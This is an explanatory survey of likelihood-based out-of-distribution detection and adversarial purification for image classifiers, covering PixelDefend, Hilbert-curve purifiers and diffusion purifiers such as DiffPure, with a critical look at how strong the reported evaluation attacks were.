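A likelihood ratio also resolves the objection about encoding, because re-encoding divides both densities by the same factor. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that it requires an explicit guess about what outliers look like. Ren and colleagues tuned their background model using greyscale CIFAR-10 images as a substitute for unfamiliar data.

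Using the likelihood alone also means guessing how outliers are distributed. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that likelihood is the best possible detector if outliers are spread uniformly over all possible inputs. Uniformly random images look like static, and PixelCNN++ separates static from photographs perfectly. Adversarial images are far from uniform, because an attacker selects each one for its effect.

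#### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor in place of the second model. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension, the score is

S(x) = BPD(x) − L(x)

A high score means the density model needs more bits than expected for an image of that complexity. Suppose a photograph takes 3.0 bits with the model and 4.0 with the compressor, and a house number takes 2.2 and 2.6. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives scores of −1.0 for the photograph and −0.4 for the house number, so the house number looks more suspicious even though it has the higher likelihood.

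The table gives AUROCs for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided test measures how far an image's likelihood is from the average, so it is a single-image version of the typicality test.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Two-sided test | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.006 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.832 | 0.929 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.624 | 0.414 | 0.776 |
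| Traffic signs | 0.599 | 0.657 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.540 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.642 | 0.544 | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction works well when the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the training data. It helps little with CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, and makes TinyImageNet slightly harder to detect. Some classes in these two datasets overlap with CIFAR-10's, so part of the difficulty is inherent in the task.

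The correction could even weaken PixelDefend's detector. An oblivious attack makes an image harder for the PixelCNN to predict and harder to compress, so subtracting the compressed size would remove some of the signal the detector uses to identify the attack.

#### Combining several models

Another proposal scores an image by its average log-likelihood under several separately trained models, minus the variance of those log-likelihoods. This score, known as WAIC, had a reported AUROC of 1.000 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its performance. For MNIST against Fashion MNIST, Ren and colleagues measured 0.221, compared with 0.766 in the original report.

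### Classifying and detecting with one model

A likelihood that ignores labels cannot show whether the classifier's answer fits the image. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, therefore use one generative model for both jobs. It learns how probable an image x is for each label y, and picks a label by Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

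The researchers tested three ways to reject an image. Marginal detection rejects images with a low p(x), as PixelDefend's detector does. Logit detection rejects an image if the joint probability of the image and its predicted label is low. The third method rejects images whose label probabilities look unusual for the predicted class.

Logit detection addresses the weakness that the joint attack exploited. If an attacker makes the model label a ship "frog", the altered image must also be probable as a picture of a frog to pass. With a perfect model, the image would pass only if it really looked like a frog or was ambiguous.

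Real models fell well short of this on photographs. The fully generative classifiers labelled less than 50% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the researchers tested them on the simpler task of telling aeroplanes from frogs. These classifiers kept between 67% and 84% accuracy under PGD with changes of up to about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. SPSA fooled them less often than PGD did, which suggests that hidden gradients don't explain this accuracy. But with changes of up to about 25, marginal and logit detection failed to catch FGSM images that fooled the classifiers, even though the changes were visible.

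Those attacks did not target the detector, but Li and colleagues also designed one that targeted the classifier and the detector together. It lowered the detection rate, but the classifier then labelled more of the images correctly, so the attack could not defeat both at once. This is a better result than PixelDefend's detector achieved, but it shows only that this attack failed, and the researchers do not claim that their models would withstand every attack.

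On the full ten-class task, modelling the internal features of a pretrained VGG network worked better than modelling raw pixels. It kept clean accuracy at about 90% and improved robustness and detection compared with the VGG network alone.

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), however, shows that even a near-perfect conditional generative model cannot be guaranteed to reject adversarial images with high probability. This is probably because training maximizes average likelihood on real images, which barely constrains the likelihoods a model assigns to images that almost never occur. In the paper's experiments, the conditional models were robust on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. To investigate why, the researchers placed MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The resulting images are as hard to model as photographs, but their digits are still easy to classify.

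### Likelihood-based detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now generally accept that raw likelihood is a poor way to detect unfamiliar images. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) call it "notoriously unreliable" in *The Signal in the Noise*. They still use a generative model, a flow, but they examine the noise array it produces from each image instead of the likelihood. For a familiar image, this array should look like a random draw from the flow's noise distribution. They found that unfamiliar images produce highly atypical noise in ways that the likelihood does not capture. Their test works on single images, needs no examples of outliers and controls the rate of false alarms. They report that it does not favour simple images.

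*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier fixes, including likelihood ratios, typicality and complexity corrections, for reducing each decision to one or a few numbers. It uses a model built from many small probability calculations and keeps the result of each one, but it tests batches of images, not single images. Järve and colleagues still use likelihood, but they compute it on the internal features of a ResNet-18 instead of on pixels. They trained a diffusion model on those features to find out whether the problem is density estimation itself or only its application to pixels.

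Researchers still use the older scores for comparison. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applies them to recordings of brain activity, in a benchmark that includes plain likelihood, typicality and a method that combines several statistics from the same model.

Most of this work concerns data that is unfamiliar by accident, so good results do not show that a detector would withstand an attacker. For detectors meant to catch adversarial images, researchers now use joint attacks like the one that defeated the PixelCNN. Zhou and colleagues, for example, test their 2026 detector with a PGD attack that has full access to both the classifier and the detector. It searches for perturbations that maximise

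classifier's loss − detection statistic

so the attack loses ground whenever a change that fools the classifier also makes the batch look more suspicious.

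## Later purifiers built on the same idea

PixelDefend's failure left open whether a better way of using a density model would survive an adaptive attack. In *Hilbert-based Generative Defense for Adversarial Examples* (ICCV 2019), Bai, Feng and colleagues kept the PixelCNN and the greedy search but changed the order in which the purifier visits the pixels. Under BPDA, they measured 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for PixelDefend and 52% for the strongest version of their own defence, but their attack was probably too short to establish this improvement.

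### A different path through the image

In raster order, a pixel in a 32-pixel-wide image comes 32 places after the one directly above it, and the first pixel of each new row comes right after one on the opposite side of the image. Bai and colleagues argue that this order makes it hard for a PixelCNN to model local features.

They use a Hilbert curve instead. The curve divides a square into four quadrants and visits them in a U shape, for example up the left side and down the right. It then divides each quadrant in the same way, turning the smaller U shapes so their ends meet, and repeats until every square is a single pixel. A 32 by 32 image takes five rounds. The width and height have to be powers of two, so Fashion MNIST's 28 by 28 images would need padding or resizing.

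The rule for changing each value is the same as in PixelDefend, with the same radius of 16.

Each step along a Hilbert curve joins two pixels that share an edge, but other neighbouring pixels can be far apart on the curve. In the example above, the first and last quadrants touch along the lower half of the image's centre line, where 16 pairs of neighbouring pixels have at least 512 other pixels between them in the sequence. In raster order, neighbours are never more than 32 places apart.

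There are also reasons to doubt that distance along the sequence matters much. An ordinary PixelCNN is convolutional, so it can use the pixel above directly, however much earlier in the sequence that pixel came. A Hilbert curve also doesn't give the model more neighbours. In any order, one pixel of each pair that shares an edge comes before the other, so pixels in a 32 by 32 image always have an average of 1.94 already visited neighbours.

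Bai and colleagues show that consecutive pixel values are more strongly correlated along a Hilbert curve than in raster order. However, much of the difference may come from just 31 of the 1,023 steps in raster order, which jump between rows while the rest go to a horizontal neighbour.

With a perfect density model, the order in which values are processed would not affect an image's probability, because the chain rule gives the same product in any order. The order could still affect the greedy search, which depends on the values it has already fixed.

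### Eight curves and a vote

Rotating and mirroring the image gives eight different Hilbert curves. The ensemble version purifies the received image once along each curve, classifies the eight results and takes the most common label. It then returns the purified image whose prediction is closest to that label.

The published algorithm has an error in this last step. It selects the image with the largest cross-entropy, a measure of disagreement, and therefore the one furthest from the vote, when according to the written description it should select the closest.

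An ensemble could help because the curves give each pixel different predecessors, so an attacker's change may survive purification along one curve but not another. The ensemble requires eight purifications for every classification.

### Accuracy with and without an adaptive attack

Bai and colleagues tested the defences on a 50-layer ResNet with 90% accuracy on clean images. Their PGD tests appear to have been oblivious, with the attack aimed at the bare classifier:

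| Defence | PGD, budget 2 | PGD, budget 8 | PGD, budget 16 | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 82% | 73% | 56% | 15% |
| Eight raster orders | 82% | 74% | 59% | no result |
| One Hilbert curve | 82% | 75% | 64% | 39% |
| Four Hilbert curves | no result | no result | no result | 49% |
| Eight Hilbert curves | 82% | 77% | 66% | 52% |

The paper also reports a clean accuracy of 90% for every purified system, the same as for the ResNet alone. That figure was probably measured without purification, which lowered accuracy by about seven points in the original experiments. The 82% at the smallest budget is probably a better estimate of the purified systems' clean accuracy.

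The Hilbert curve made little difference except at the largest budget and under BPDA. On images made to attack the ResNet and then submitted to a VGG, one Hilbert curve beat PixelDefend by only two or three points at every setting. Under BPDA it led by 24 points. If the new pixel order produced better images, some of that advantage should have appeared in the other tests at a budget of 8. The gap appeared mainly under BPDA, so that attack may have been less well suited to the new purifier.

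The table also lacks a comparison to separate the effect of the curve from that of voting. An ensemble of eight raster orders did slightly better than PixelDefend under PGD, but Bai and colleagues report no BPDA result for it.

### A short attack

The BPDA attack ran for at most 20 steps of size 0.5, almost certainly on a 0 to 255 scale. That is the paper's stated default, and its PGD attack used steps of size 1 with budgets of 2, 8 and 16. On a 0 to 1 scale, a step of 0.5 would cross half the colour range.

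So the attack could move a colour value by at most 10. The paper gives the budget as "8/16" but lists only one accuracy for each defence, so it is unclear which budget the figures describe. With a budget of 16, the attack could not have come near the limit. With a budget of 8, a value that starts unchanged ends at the limit only if at least 18 of the 20 steps go in the same direction. BPDA's gradients are approximate, so for many values more than two steps would have gone the other way. By comparison, Athalye and colleagues used at least 100 steps.

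The number of steps the attack needed also suggests that it stopped too early:

| Defence | Average steps, counting unbroken images as 20 | Estimated average for broken images |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 11 | 9 |
| One Hilbert curve | 14 | 10 |
| Four Hilbert curves | 16 | 12 |
| Eight Hilbert curves | 17 | 14 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and accuracies, assuming both cover the same images. Successful attacks against eight curves took about 14 of the 20 available steps, so others may have been close to succeeding when they reached the limit. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the limit affects these averages, but they expect a longer attack to widen the gap between the defences. A longer attack could also lower every defence's accuracy.

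In a plot of the classifier's loss for one image during the attack, the sharp rise came six or seven steps later with a Hilbert curve than with PixelDefend, but the loss kept trending upward with both methods. That delay can save an image from a 20-step attack but may make little difference against a 1,000-step attack.

The same plot includes a version that picks one of the eight curves at random at each step. Its loss sometimes fell, which Bai and colleagues take as a sign that randomness helps. The loss could also have fallen because the attack took a step against one purifier and then faced a different one. An attacker who expects this would average gradients over many random choices. The paper reports no accuracy for the random version.

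The ensemble needs an attack of its own as well, because following the gradient for one purified image may leave the other seven, and therefore the vote, unchanged. Bai and colleagues do not explain how their attack dealt with this. A simple approach would be to average the classifier's gradient over all eight:

(1/8) · Σᵢ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = gᵢ(x)

where gᵢ is the purifier that follows curve i. At PixelDefend's published speed of 3.6 images per second, 100 steps of this attack would take under four minutes per image.

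The Hilbert paper also reports no gradient-free attack like the one Uesato and colleagues had already run against PixelDefend. No independent group seems to have attacked Hilbert-based PixelDefend since, so the 52% figure still comes from the developers' own test, which used a weak attack.

### A worse density model

Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to better modelling of the dependencies between pixels, but their likelihood figures are evidence against this. The Hilbert model scored 3.4 bits per dimension on test images, while the PixelCNN++ they used for ordinary PixelDefend scored 2.92. Over 3,072 colour values, the difference is about 1,475 bits, so the Hilbert model gave a typical photograph a probability about 2^1,475 times lower.

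This does not prove that Hilbert order is worse, because the Hilbert model may have had less training or a weaker design than the PixelCNN++, which was a finished model released by OpenAI. Likelihood is also a poor measure of whether a purifier keeps the details that a classifier needs. But the Hilbert model predicts photographs less well, so better prediction is unlikely to be the reason its defence works.

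The weaker model may even have made the attack less effective. If its predictions were further from the actual values, purification would change images more, and the identity would approximate it less well. Bai and colleagues could have tested this by measuring how much each purifier changed clean images, or by training a raster model to the same 3.4 bits per dimension.

### The Gaussian theorem

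The paper also offers a theorem on when greedy search finds "the optimal clean image". It assumes that images follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, in which each pixel has a mean μᵢ and every pair of pixels has a fixed covariance. Once the search has fixed the first pixel at x̂₁, the most probable value of the second is

x̂₂ = μ₂ + [cov(x₁, x₂) / var(x₁)] · (x̂₁ − μ₁)

If x̂₁ equals μ₁, the correction is zero and x̂₂ equals μ₂. The same happens at every later pixel, so the search recovers all the means. An error in the first pixel spreads to later pixels. For example, if both means are 100 and the ratio in brackets is 0.9, a first pixel of 108 makes 107.2 the most probable value for the second.

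The mathematics is sound up to this point, but the "clean image" in the proof is the most probable image under the whole distribution. For a Gaussian, that is the mean image, so the theorem describes a purifier that turns a ship and a frog into the same picture. PixelDefend prevents this with its defence radius, which the proof leaves out.

According to the theorem, the search also finds the clean image with a probability of at least 1/(2ε_attack), or one in 16 at a budget of 8. This bound seems to depend on the error in the first pixel being a random draw from the allowed range, but an attacker chooses that error and can avoid zero.

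The argument doesn't depend on the Hilbert curve either. It holds for any pixel order, including raster order, so it gives no reason to prefer the new method. It also leaves out the classifier, whose mistakes determine whether an attack succeeds.

### ShieldNets

*ShieldNets* (Theagarajan et al., 2019) also puts a PixelCNN in front of a classifier that the defender cannot change. Its stated aim is to concentrate probability in regions free of adversarial examples, whereas PixelDefend looks for images that are probable under the training data. The researchers tested it on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

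### From greedy search to diffusion

Later purifiers change all the pixels together in many small steps. An energy-based model gives each image an energy U(x), with lower energy for more probable images, and purifies by repeating

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + η · zₖ

where η sets the step size and zₖ is fresh random noise. Score-based models learn the gradient of the log-density directly.

Diffusion purifiers add noise to the received image to drown out the attacker's changes, then remove the noise with a network trained to denoise photographs. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It uses a type of diffusion model that Yang Song, PixelDefend's first author, helped to develop. DiffPure outputs a random sample rather than the most probable nearby image, so it should over-smooth less than a purifier that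 maximises likelihood.

Long loops were again hard to differentiate because storing every intermediate result took too much memory, so many researchers used BPDA instead. Using BPDA on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, Nie and colleagues listed accuracy under attack of 9% for PixelDefend, 55% for an energy-based purifier, 70% for a score-based one and 81% for DiffPure. With another method of estimating gradients, they measured 71% for DiffPure. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) reduced this to 47% by computing gradients through a shortened denoising process.

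BPDA flattered the newer purifiers. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), diffusion purifiers substantially alter even clean images, so the identity is a poor stand-in for them. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai compared BPDA with exact gradients on 510 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8, combining 50 purifications of each image:

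| Purifier | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86% | 42% |
| Diffusion with discrete steps | 76% | 35% |
| Energy-based, retrained | 50% | 6% |

Du and colleagues had to retrain the energy-based model because the original gave an attacker no useful gradient. Each purification step has the derivative I − (η²/2)·H, where H contains the second derivatives of U. The original network was piecewise linear, so H was zero almost everywhere and even the exact gradient was the same as BPDA's. That model kept 53.5% accuracy, but this may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence.

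Purifiers that add random noise can give the same image different labels on different runs. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Kassis and colleagues corrected errors in earlier gradient code and attacked 256 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8. DiffPure's accuracy was 39% by majority vote over ten purifications, but 17% if one wrong label among the ten counted as a successful attack, as it might when an attacker can resubmit an image. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4, the figures for one classifier were 30% and 12%.

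Another purifier, MimicDiffusion, reportedly reached about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its developers' code omitted the only path by which gradients could reach the input. With that path restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 26% accuracy, using a majority vote over 128 purifications.

Diffusion purifiers still do better than PixelDefend's 9% accuracy under attack, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes this mainly to randomness, which keeps the attacker from finding an effective direction. When the attacker knew the random draws in advance, the purifiers removed perturbations poorly. Nie and colleagues list an adversarially trained network from 2021 that kept 65% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, well above the current figures for DiffPure.

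Majority voting also failed against an attack that Kassis and colleagues designed to resist noise. The attack spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits them by a measure of visual similarity rather than by a fixed budget per colour value. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. *TARO* (2026) presents a newer diffusion purifier that stayed much more robust under this attack, while a version of DiffPure again fell to 0%. Like the 71% for DiffPure and the 93% for MimicDiffusion, this result comes from the purifier's own developers.
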